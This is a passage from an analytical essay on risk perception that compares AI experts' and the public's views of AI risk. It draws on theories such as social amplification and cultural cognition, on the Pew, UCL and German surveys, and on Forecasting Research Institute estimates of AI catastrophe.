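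According to Science News' *Risky Business*, Slovic and his colleagues noticed in the early 1990s that white American men rated hazards from nuclear waste to street drugs as much less threatening than white women or people of other races did, a pattern known as the "white male effect". If a panel of engineers consists mostly of white men, its low ratings may reflect its demographics as much as its expertise. The same problem could affect comparisons between expert and public views of AI risk. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 81% of respondents were men.

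Few researchers have directly tested how accurately experts and lay people judge risk. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that had done so, and it compared a mixed group of 15 experts with lay people who were convenient to recruit. They tested insurance underwriters and university students, and report that both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. They question the assumption that experts are better at judging the size of a risk.

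Experts can also be badly overconfident once they go beyond their data. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven ranges would miss about once in 128 attempts.

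People also tend to underestimate causes of failure that are left off a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start, and for some respondents they removed causes that accounted for a large share of failures. In one version, these respondents should have made the "all other problems" category about six times larger to cover the missing causes, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of catastrophe from a list of scenarios could easily make the same mistake.

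How a question is worded can affect the answer more than who is asked. When researchers asked how many people die out of every 100,000 who catch influenza, the average answer was 393. When they told other people that 80 million catch it in a normal year and asked for the total deaths, the average answer implied only 6 deaths per 100,000. Wording alone produced this gap, which would look like a profound disagreement if it appeared between experts and the public.

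### How reactions grow after an accident

Ratings of hazards can't show how worry spreads. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The release of radioactivity was small and unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wanted to explain how an event that experts considered minor could have such consequences.

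They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. Information about a hazard passes through a series of "stations", including scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station notices only some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new message. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which people also react to.

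During the Three Mile Island accident, reports spread that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. Dramatic news like this amplifies concern, and heavy coverage can do the same even when it is accurate. Public disputes between experts can also amplify concern, because people conclude that nobody understands the hazard. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. These are by far the riskiest stages of operation, so some of the precautions may have increased the danger.

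How far a reaction spreads also depends on what people think the event shows about the risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can make people expect worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues list other events that could have the same effect. When an official or a company manager resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that those in charge are hiding something. When a regulator points out that a contaminant is less dangerous than everyday risks, people may infer that the regulator doesn't care about them. An AI company that compared its product's dangers with those of driving might get the same response.

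Society can also weaken a warning signal about a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues give radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that attracted little concern. Experts also contribute to this. In 1984, when the public was anxious about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying the pesticide ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, and little about exposure through the air.

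Critics have questioned what is being amplified. Kasperson and colleagues deny that a "true" risk exists apart from a socially "distorted" one, yet they set out to explain strong reactions to risks that experts rate as minor, which treats the experts' rating as the baseline. Steve Rayner made a similar objection. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) cite a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped organise the history but could not show whether society's response was appropriate. They also report the complaint that the framework is untestable, and concede that it is not a theory.

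*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Lynn Frewer and her colleagues that followed opinion on genetically modified food in Britain. Perceived risk rose with media coverage and fell as coverage faded, but people's belief in the benefits stayed low for at least another year. A burst of stories about an AI accident could likewise have a lasting effect on how useful people think AI is, even after their fear has gone.

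### Ignorance as an explanation

Officials often assume that a worried public doesn't understand the science and would calm down if somebody explained it. Sociologists call this assumption the deficit model. In a 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues argue that it still has too much influence on governments and scientific bodies.

A well-known case of experts misjudging a hazard involved sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, and at first expected the ban to last about three weeks. Its scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the caesium stayed available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions ended only in 2012.

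The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, who knew little about radiation but a lot about sheep. In one trial, scientists penned sheep on plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the trial for much the same reason. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957 and whose managers had a reputation for secrecy. Teaching them radiation physics would not have removed that suspicion, because they doubted that officials were honest.

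Sociologists use cases like this to make two objections to the deficit model. It recognises only the kind of knowledge experts have, and it attributes distrust to ignorance when distrust may be a reasonable response to an institution's record. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, similarly question the assumption that public trust should always be restored.

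Wynne studied a dispute in which the experts had made a serious mistake, so his case doesn't show that ignorance never matters. In other disputes the public has been wrong, as many parents were when they believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. People can also apply the deficit model to experts. Someone who learns how many of Field's respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" may conclude that these experts would worry more about AI if they had read the literature. Some might, but others may have reasons for doubt, drawn from building the systems, that the literature doesn't address.

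### When knowledge divides people

Climate change gave researchers a chance to test the deficit model on a large scale. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) measured people's scientific knowledge, numerical skill and cultural values. People with more knowledge or numerical skill were, on average, slightly less concerned about climate change. If ignorance explained why many Americans were unconcerned, the most scientifically literate should have been the most worried.

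According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Dan Kahan's research group, the people with the most knowledge and technical skill were the most polarised, which the averages did not show. Greater knowledge went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

Kahan calls his explanation cultural cognition. A person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. People therefore tend to accept evidence that fits their group's views, and those who reason well are better at finding such evidence and at finding flaws in the rest. In a survey of 1,500 American adults described in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, people's values also correlated strongly with their beliefs about whether there was a scientific consensus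 on climate change, nuclear waste and handguns.

Kahan's climate survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that learning science polarizes them. People who follow politics closely may both know more science and pay more attention to what their side says. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2022) reviews later findings that extend the pattern. Americans with more scientific knowledge were also more politically divided over stem cells, the big bang and human evolution. Closer attention to science news was associated with more support for climate policy among strong liberals and less among strong conservatives.

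Other research points to limits in Kahan's theory. *Forest Owners' Response to Climate Change* (2016) found that a university education explained forest owners' responses better than their values did. Forest owners may lose money if they misjudge climate change, so they may have more reason than most people to put accuracy ahead of loyalty. The experiments in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (2015) showed that stating the level of scientific agreement as a number raised Americans' estimates of it, about equally among liberals and conservatives. This suggests that cultural loyalties don't block every fact, though raising someone's estimate of what scientists think is easier than changing their vote. Critics also complain that the theory never clearly defines culture and conflates it with political ideology.

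### The certainty trough

These accounts all compare experts with lay people. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie instead compared people by how close they were to the technology. He studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles and found that the people who designed and tested them knew how many assumptions lay behind the published accuracy figures. Managers and officers who used the figures but hadn't produced them were more confident. People outside the programme, such as critics of nuclear weapons or supporters of rival bombers, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident group sits in a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

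If the trough holds for AI, an engineer who trains models should be less sure about what the models will do than an executive who sells them or a minister who buys them. People one step removed from the work could be the source of both confident reassurance and confident predictions of doom. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their survey supports a related idea, that distance from a technology makes it seem more impressive. They found a wide range of views among AI researchers, but this doesn't show that the researchers were uncertain, because people who disagree can each be sure they are right. A better test would be to ask engineers, managers and outsiders how confident they are about the same claim.

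MacKenzie drew his curve as a sketch, and almost any result will fit it unless researchers assign people to positions before asking for their opinions. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company could count as an insider because she tests the models, or as someone one step removed because she doesn't build them.

### Ozone and climate change

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most of them. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve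 their use of CFCs by 1999, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

Citizens and chemists converged on policy, but they may not have given similar probabilities of harm. Their convergence didn't depend on complete proof either, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

American opinion on climate change became more divided by party even as climate scientists grew more confident. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun, but ten years later Democrats were far more likely to say so. In 2012 the sociologist Aaron McCright called the subject "immediately polarizing" in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, which compared its cultural impact with that of abortion.

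The psychometric approach doesn't explain this contrast well. Both hazards were global, invisible, delayed and new to most people. Ozone loss was directly linked to skin cancer, which people dread, so it may have worried them slightly more. But dread can't explain why Americans came to disagree so much more about the climate within ten years, when the hazard had hardly changed. Kahan's account fits better, because what accepting the evidence means to a group can change in that time.

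The two cases suggest several conditions that might help experts and the public to agree on policy.

| Candidate condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate change in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| People can see that experts agree | Largely | Experts agree, but many people doubt it |
| The harm is easy to picture | Skin cancer and a "hole" | Many different harms over decades |
| The remedy is limited | A few chemicals, with substitutes in prospect | Changes to energy, transport and farming |
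| Industry accepts controls | The largest producer backed limits from 1986 | Many fossil-fuel companies resisted |
| Accepting the evidence doesn't mean siding with opponents | Mostly | Often not |

Kahan stresses the last condition. In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), he calls for discussion in which no group sees accepting evidence as a betrayal.

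Comparing ozone and climate can't show which of the five conditions mattered. All five differ between the two cases in the same direction, so any one of them might explain the outcome and the others might be irrelevant. The conditions may also affect one another. For example, a costly remedy gives companies a reason to resist, and their resistance can turn a scientific question into a partisan one. Vuori's worry about hindsight applies here too.

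Changes within one country are somewhat better evidence, because more stays the same. The growth of the partisan gap in the United States suggests that the physical hazard doesn't by itself determine how people judge it, although it doesn't show how much party leaders, lobbying and the media each contributed.

AI researchers still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, whereas most atmospheric scientists eventually agreed about ozone and most climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. A citizen who wants to follow the experts on AI therefore has to choose which ones to follow.

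### Where the predictions differ

Most of these accounts explain worry, whereas securitisation theory explains when an audience accepts that something threatens survival and would justify exceptional measures. Worry can grow without such measures. The Three Mile Island accident alarmed people around the world, but the American government responded mainly with stricter rules from its existing nuclear regulator. The Montreal Protocol shows that experts, citizens and governments can agree on strong action through ordinary diplomacy, with phased cuts and no emergency powers.

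Suppose an AI system at a hospital gives dozens of patients the wrong drug and two of them die, but no politician calls it a threat to the nation. Social amplification theory implies that concern could spread widely, because people would take the accident as a sign that nobody understands the system. Securitisation theory implies that the public won't accept exceptional measures until someone with authority argues for them. If people demanded emergency powers without such a speaker, that would count against the theory, or at least against the version in which securitisation starts with a speech.

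If ten years pass without an accident and most people use AI every day, the psychometric approach predicts that worry will fall as AI becomes familiar, whatever politicians say. According to securitisation theory, by contrast, people can suddenly come to see a familiar technology as a threat if a trusted speaker presents it as one. For example, a government might persuade people that the assistant they had used on their phones for years was a foreign weapon.

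The accounts also differ over whether a proposed remedy affects how dangerous people think AI is. If cultural cognition is right, a person who dislikes regulation should judge AI less dangerous when a warning comes with a plan for a new regulator than when the same warning comes with a plan for private insurance. Securitisation theory gives no particular reason to expect this difference.

Balzacq's version of securitisation theory is harder to distinguish from the other explanations, because dread, familiarity and group loyalty could all count as features of the audience. To test it fairly against the others, researchers would need to measure those features first and then check whether the speaker and the form of the warning still made a difference.

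## Surveys that put similar questions to experts and the public

Four research teams have asked experts and the public the same or similar questions about AI, so their surveys can show how much the two groups differ and in which direction. The questions were mostly about hopes, everyday worries and regulation, and rarely about anything close to a catastrophe.

### Pew's paired surveys

The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses and weighted their answers to match the population. No equivalent list of AI experts exists, so Pew collected the names of people who had spoken or published at any of 21 conferences, including NeurIPS, trade shows, and meetings on fairness and law. Two-thirds of the experts who replied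 worked at a college or university, 40% were students, and about three-quarters were men.

Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of the public. The gap was wider when the two groups were asked about themselves, with 76% of experts and 24% of the public saying AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

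Experts and the public agreed much more about government regulation of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups worried more about too little regulation than about too much. Among the public, 58% feared that the government would not go far enough and 21% that it would go too far, compared with 56% and 28% of experts. Most people in each group also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

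This is convergence in policy only in a loose sense, because the question about regulation didn't mention a particular policy. A researcher who wants companies to label AI-generated images and a citizen who wants the government to shut down the laboratories could both answer that regulation will not go far enough. We also can't tell from the answers whether people support exceptional measures, the subject of securitisation theory.

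Among the experts, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. University experts would therefore probably be more sceptical than industry experts of a reassuring statement from an AI company.

### Hopes and fears in ten areas of life

Pew also asked how AI would affect ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. Respondents could expect a positive effect, a negative effect or an equal mix, or say they weren't sure. The table gives the percentages who expected a positive or negative effect. Some are sums of rounded figures and may be off by a percentage point.

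| Area | Positive: experts | Positive: public | Negative: experts | Negative: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 4 | 19 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 9 | 36 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 9 | 31 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 | 39 |
| The environment | 36 | 20 | 38 | 25 |
| Criminal justice | 32 | 18 | 31 | 32 |
| Personal relationships | 21 | 8 | 43 | 47 |
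| News | 18 | 10 | 56 | 51 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 61 | 50 |

Averaged over the ten areas, 45% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect, while 30% of experts and 36% of the public expected a negative one. The groups therefore differed much more over benefits than over harms. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on the environment, news and elections.

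Part of this lopsidedness comes from people who weren't sure. On average, 21% of the public and 6% of experts gave that answer, which lowers both the positive and the negative shares. Without them, 48% of experts and 25% of the public were positive, and 32% of experts and 46% of the public were negative. The two groups still differ more on benefits (about 23 points) than on harms (about 14), but the imbalance is much smaller than in the raw figures.

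In a separate question, both groups rated their concern about seven specific problems. Inaccurate information, impersonation and the misuse of personal data were the top three for both. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed most over job loss, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts that concerned, and over people losing connection with one another, with 57% and 37%.

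Experts were, however, more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% against 33%) and the number of lawyers. The two groups gave almost identical answers about cashiers and journalists. Yet 64% of the public thought AI would mean fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts. Many experts may expect new jobs to replace the old ones, or they may worry less about job losses because they don't expect to lose their own jobs.

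### "Major harm to humans"

Pew also asked a question closer to catastrophic risk: how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% chose extremely or very likely and 18% thought it unlikely, while 20% of experts chose extremely or very likely and 46% thought it unlikely. Excluding people who weren't sure, the two groups' answers were nearly opposite, with 41% of the public calling major harm highly likely and 21% calling it unlikely, compared with 21% and 48% of experts.

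Pew didn't define "major harm", so we can't read these answers as estimates of catastrophic risk. One person may have imagined human extinction, and another a series of fatal driverless car crashes. An expert who considers extinction impossible could still have called major harm very likely. But the experts' optimism had limits, since half of them thought major harm was at least somewhat likely.

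The public was also more likely than experts to expect AI to "think on its own" within 20 years, with 40% of the public and 25% of experts calling this extremely or very likely. People who picture AI as an independent mind may find it easier to imagine it turning on them. Researchers would need to check whether the same respondents held both views.

### Whether the mix of experts explains the gap

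The "white male effect", the tendency of white men to rate risks lower than other people do, could create a false difference between experts and the public. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

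The gap also remains in Pew's other published breakdowns. Women were the least optimistic group of experts, at 36%, but they were still more optimistic than Asian adults, the most optimistic group among the public, at 31% (a figure that represents only those who speak English). Age made almost no difference among experts. Experts at private companies were somewhat more optimistic than those at universities (63% against 55%), which fits the suspicion that people favour technology they earn a living from, but the university experts were still far more hopeful than the public. Education is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, since 86% of the experts had a postgraduate education, but the published tables don't show how Americans with a similar education answered.

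Experience with AI may matter more than demographics. Almost all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of US adults. Among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Experts may know how to get better results, or have jobs where chatbots are more useful. Liking AI could also lead to experience with it, since people who already like AI are more likely to study it and keep using it.

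### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

Pew's questions don't separate how dangerous people think AI is from how much the danger matters to them. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), a German study in *AI & Society* by Philipp Brauner, a communication researcher at RWTH Aachen University, and his colleagues, comes closer. The researchers collected ratings of 71 short scenarios about the future of AI, including medical diagnosis, autonomous weapons and political decision-making, from about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. For each scenario, participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial they thought it was, and how positively or negatively they felt about it overall.

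The experts thought AI's capabilities were more likely to materialise, more useful and less dangerous than the public did. osna.fm's short news item *Expert Consensus Suggests AI Risks Are Undervalued Compared to Public Concern* reports these findings correctly, but its headline suggests the opposite.

The likelihood ratings show that Brauner's experts expected AI to do more than the public expected. General doubt about AI's abilities, which leads some people to dismiss its dangers, is therefore unlikely to explain why these experts saw less risk. They may still have doubted particular abilities, as Pew's experts doubted that AI would think on its own.

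Overall ratings also depend on how much weight people give to risk. Suppose Anna and Ben both score AI-assisted diagnosis 6 for benefit and 4 for risk. Anna counts each point of risk twice, so her total is 6 − 8 = −2, and she opposes it. Ben counts each point of risk as half, so his total is 6 − 2 = 4, and he supports it. They agree about what the technology will do, but a researcher who asked only for their overall opinions might conclude that Anna was badly informed. If new evidence changed both their risk scores by the same amount, Anna's total would move four times as far as Ben's.

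A study with many scenarios can estimate how much weight people give to risk and to benefit by checking how closely their overall ratings follow their ratings of each. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the experts in Brauner's study put potential benefits ahead of hazards. The experts therefore seem to have differed from the public in their values as well as in what they expected AI to do, so better forecasts alone might not lead the two groups to agree.

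The study covered 71 scenarios with only 119 experts, so a difference on any single scenario, such as autonomous weapons, could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more trustworthy. The experts were all academics, so the study can't show how engineers at AI companies would weigh the same scenarios.

### AI researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed many more experts but had no public sample of their own. They invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from around the world. To compare these researchers with the public, they reused questions from earlier British surveys, including one the Office for National Statistics ran in 2023.

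Among the researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced, compared with 57% of the British public in the ONS survey. The risks were greater according to 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public. The two groups differed most clearly on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Among the public, 36% didn't think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

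The groups gave much more similar answers about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe this as a surprising convergence, but the two groups converge only in how they rank the concerns at the top of the list. Ticking "cybercrime" doesn't show whether someone expects a few more fraudulent emails or the collapse of the banking system. In Pew's American surveys, the public and experts also agreed on their top three concerns, and two of those (false information and the misuse of personal data) closely match the UCL list. The same result in two countries with different lists makes it less likely that the wording produced the agreement.

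The public's "don't know" answers also complicate these comparisons. In the UCL survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work, compared with 37% of the British public. But 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of the public wanted explicit permission, roughly the same share as among the academics.

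### The one thing that most worries researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. The team gave each of the 3,718 answers up to three category labels. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. The team concludes that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, and that public debate exaggerates the importance of existential risk to the field.

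The figure is good evidence that few researchers think of extinction first, but much weaker evidence that they think it is unlikely. As the surveys on nuclear war suggest, people can believe in a danger without naming it as their biggest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation because she reads it every day.

The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (making AI systems follow human intentions and keeping them under human control, 4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these categories would make up 10.4% of researchers if every answer concerned a possible catastrophe and none had more than one label. The true share would be lower if some answers had two labels or were about milder problems, such as a system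 that makes poor decisions. It could also be higher, because a fear that terrorists will use AI to build a biological weapon would probably have been counted under malicious use, along with fears about online fraud. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers worry most about catastrophic risk, but even a share of 10.4% would leave about nine in ten naming something else.

Researchers' worries varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. About half agreed that it was, though the questionnaire didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't.

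The ONS survey didn't provide matching free-text answers from the public. Journalists sometimes contrast the 3% with public fears of extinction, but that comparison needs a survey in which members of the public also name their greatest worry in their own words. If most of them wrote about scams and jobs, the two groups might be quite similar.

### Seeing high risks and high benefits together

When a survey asks whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, someone who expects AI to cure cancer and also to cause terrible wars may answer that the two are balanced, and so may someone who expects AI to make very little difference. Pew found that 38% of experts and 38% of the public were "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life, but the two groups could still hold very different opinions.

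Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem by measuring risks and benefits separately. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao's team surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. The team then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. The table shows the percentage of scientists and of the public in each of the five resulting groups.

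| Group | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The scientists were almost twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Twice as many scientists were ambivalent as were positive, so their greater optimism does not show that they think AI is safe.

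The table also allows a rough test of whether the two groups disagree mainly about benefits. The labels suggest that "positive" people see high benefits and low risks, and that "sceptical" people see the reverse. If so, 61.5% of scientists and 25.6% of the public see high benefits (the positive and ambivalent groups combined), while 50.4% of scientists and 46.5% of the public see high risks (the sceptical and ambivalent groups combined). On these assumptions, scientists were more than twice as likely as the public to see high benefits and about equally likely to see high risks.

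### How far the gap is about benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues describe an "optimism gap" between researchers and the public, who agree much more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Bao's groups closely fit this description, and so do the answers to Pew's questions about elections, news, bias and inaccurate information. If the description is right, many attempts to calm the public are misdirected. A citizen who sees the same dangers as an expert but can't see how AI will benefit her has no obvious reason to accept those dangers. Telling her the dangers are small would not address her doubt about the benefits.

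In some surveys, experts and the public differ about AI's risks as well as its benefits. The experts in Brauner's survey saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. In Pew's survey, the public was far more worried than the experts about jobs and human connection. On "major harm to humans", the item closest to catastrophe, the two groups clearly disagreed about the harm itself. Experts and the public therefore seem to agree most about familiar harms, such as false information and stolen data, and disagree more about large changes that have yet to happen.

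One possible reason is that people can check familiar harms against experience. Someone who has received a convincing fake message knows roughly what an expert means by impersonation. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people have to rely on experts they trust, news stories and their general feelings about the technology. The surveys can't confirm this explanation, because none asked people how they reached their answers.

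Hopes and fears may also influence each other. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI may doubt that it will help the economy, and someone who expects nothing good from AI may be quicker to believe that it will do serious harm. Bao's method at least allows people to score high on both hopes and fears. For catastrophic risk, a better survey would ask the same people separately about the chance of a specified disaster, the benefits they expect, and the highest chance of disaster they would accept for those benefits.

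### How much the samples could mislead

Most of the experts whom researchers invited never replied. The response rate was 12% for Pew's expert survey, just over 4% for the UCL study (4,260 responses) and about 8% for the survey by Bao's team. Public surveys have this problem too. Although 91% of the panel members whom Pew invited completed the questionnaire, the figure falls to 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or left it. Pew could weight its public sample to match census figures, but it had no such figures for experts, and it warns that their answers represent only the people who responded.

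Pew's finding that experts are more optimistic than the public would probably hold even if all the experts had replied. The gap would disappear only if about 12% of those who didn't reply expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 56% of those who did, and such a large difference is hard to believe. The finding that the two groups agree about regulation is less certain. If 45% of the experts who didn't reply thought the government wouldn't go far enough, the figure for all experts would be about 46%, and the two groups would be 12 points apart rather than 2.

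Comparing people in different countries also adds uncertainty. The UCL team compared the British public with researchers in 92 countries, and only 11% of the researchers who gave a country worked in the UK. The team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the others on the major issues, which removes much of the concern. But the questionnaire was in English only, so the team could easily have missed researchers who publish mainly in Chinese or another language.

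The surveys also took place about a year apart, with the ONS questioning the British public in 2023 and O'Donovan and colleagues questioning researchers later. Public opinion can change quickly in that time. In Pew's American surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but was 51% a year later. If British opinion followed a similar course, the delay made little difference to the UCL comparison.

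The age of the data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what people think now. Pew and the UCL team did their fieldwork in 2024, and Brauner's article appeared in April 2026, so none of these surveys includes reactions to the AI systems and incidents of summer 2026. When Pew surveyed the public, two-thirds of American adults had never used a chatbot. Many of them have probably tried one since, which could have raised their hopes, their fears or both.

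## Probability estimates by experts, forecasters and the public

Pew's respondents chose phrases such as "very likely", and each decided what the phrase meant. Forecasting researchers define an event and a deadline and ask for a number. On a recent question of this kind, the public was less alarmed than the experts.

### A deadly event by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts, runs the LEAP panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

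Experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of an event by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer, and fewer forecasters mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

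On Pew's question about "major harm to humans", by contrast, the public was more worried than the experts. This reversal may come partly from how capable each group expects AI to become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in LEAP's previous wave, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would manage most software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

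The public was also less positive about AI, with only 42% expecting it to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. A person can expect AI to stay fairly weak, and so to cause few disasters, and still dislike its effects on jobs and friendships. The superforecasters were the most optimistic group overall but also gave the highest odds of a deadly event.

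Differences between the samples may also explain some of the reversal. LEAP's public group has about 1,400 members, most of whom had been unusually engaged in earlier research, and FRI reweights their answers to match the US population. These members may think about probabilities differently from Pew's respondents.

### Slow and rapid progress

FRI also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate answers for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and for one where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

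| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ more than twelvefold. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow scenario.

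FRI's summary of the wave gives no figures for the public on this question. We can't infer their answer from their lower estimate for the 50-death event, because people answer questions about very small chances unpredictably.

Critics have objected to how LEAP worded its scenarios. In the original 2025 version, even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no slower scenario to choose. An FRI researcher replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that *best matched* their expectations, which could include slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply is reasonable for a question about which scenario is closest, but it helps less with the catastrophe estimates, because we can't infer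 from the 2% figure how much risk the experts would see if AI stalled.

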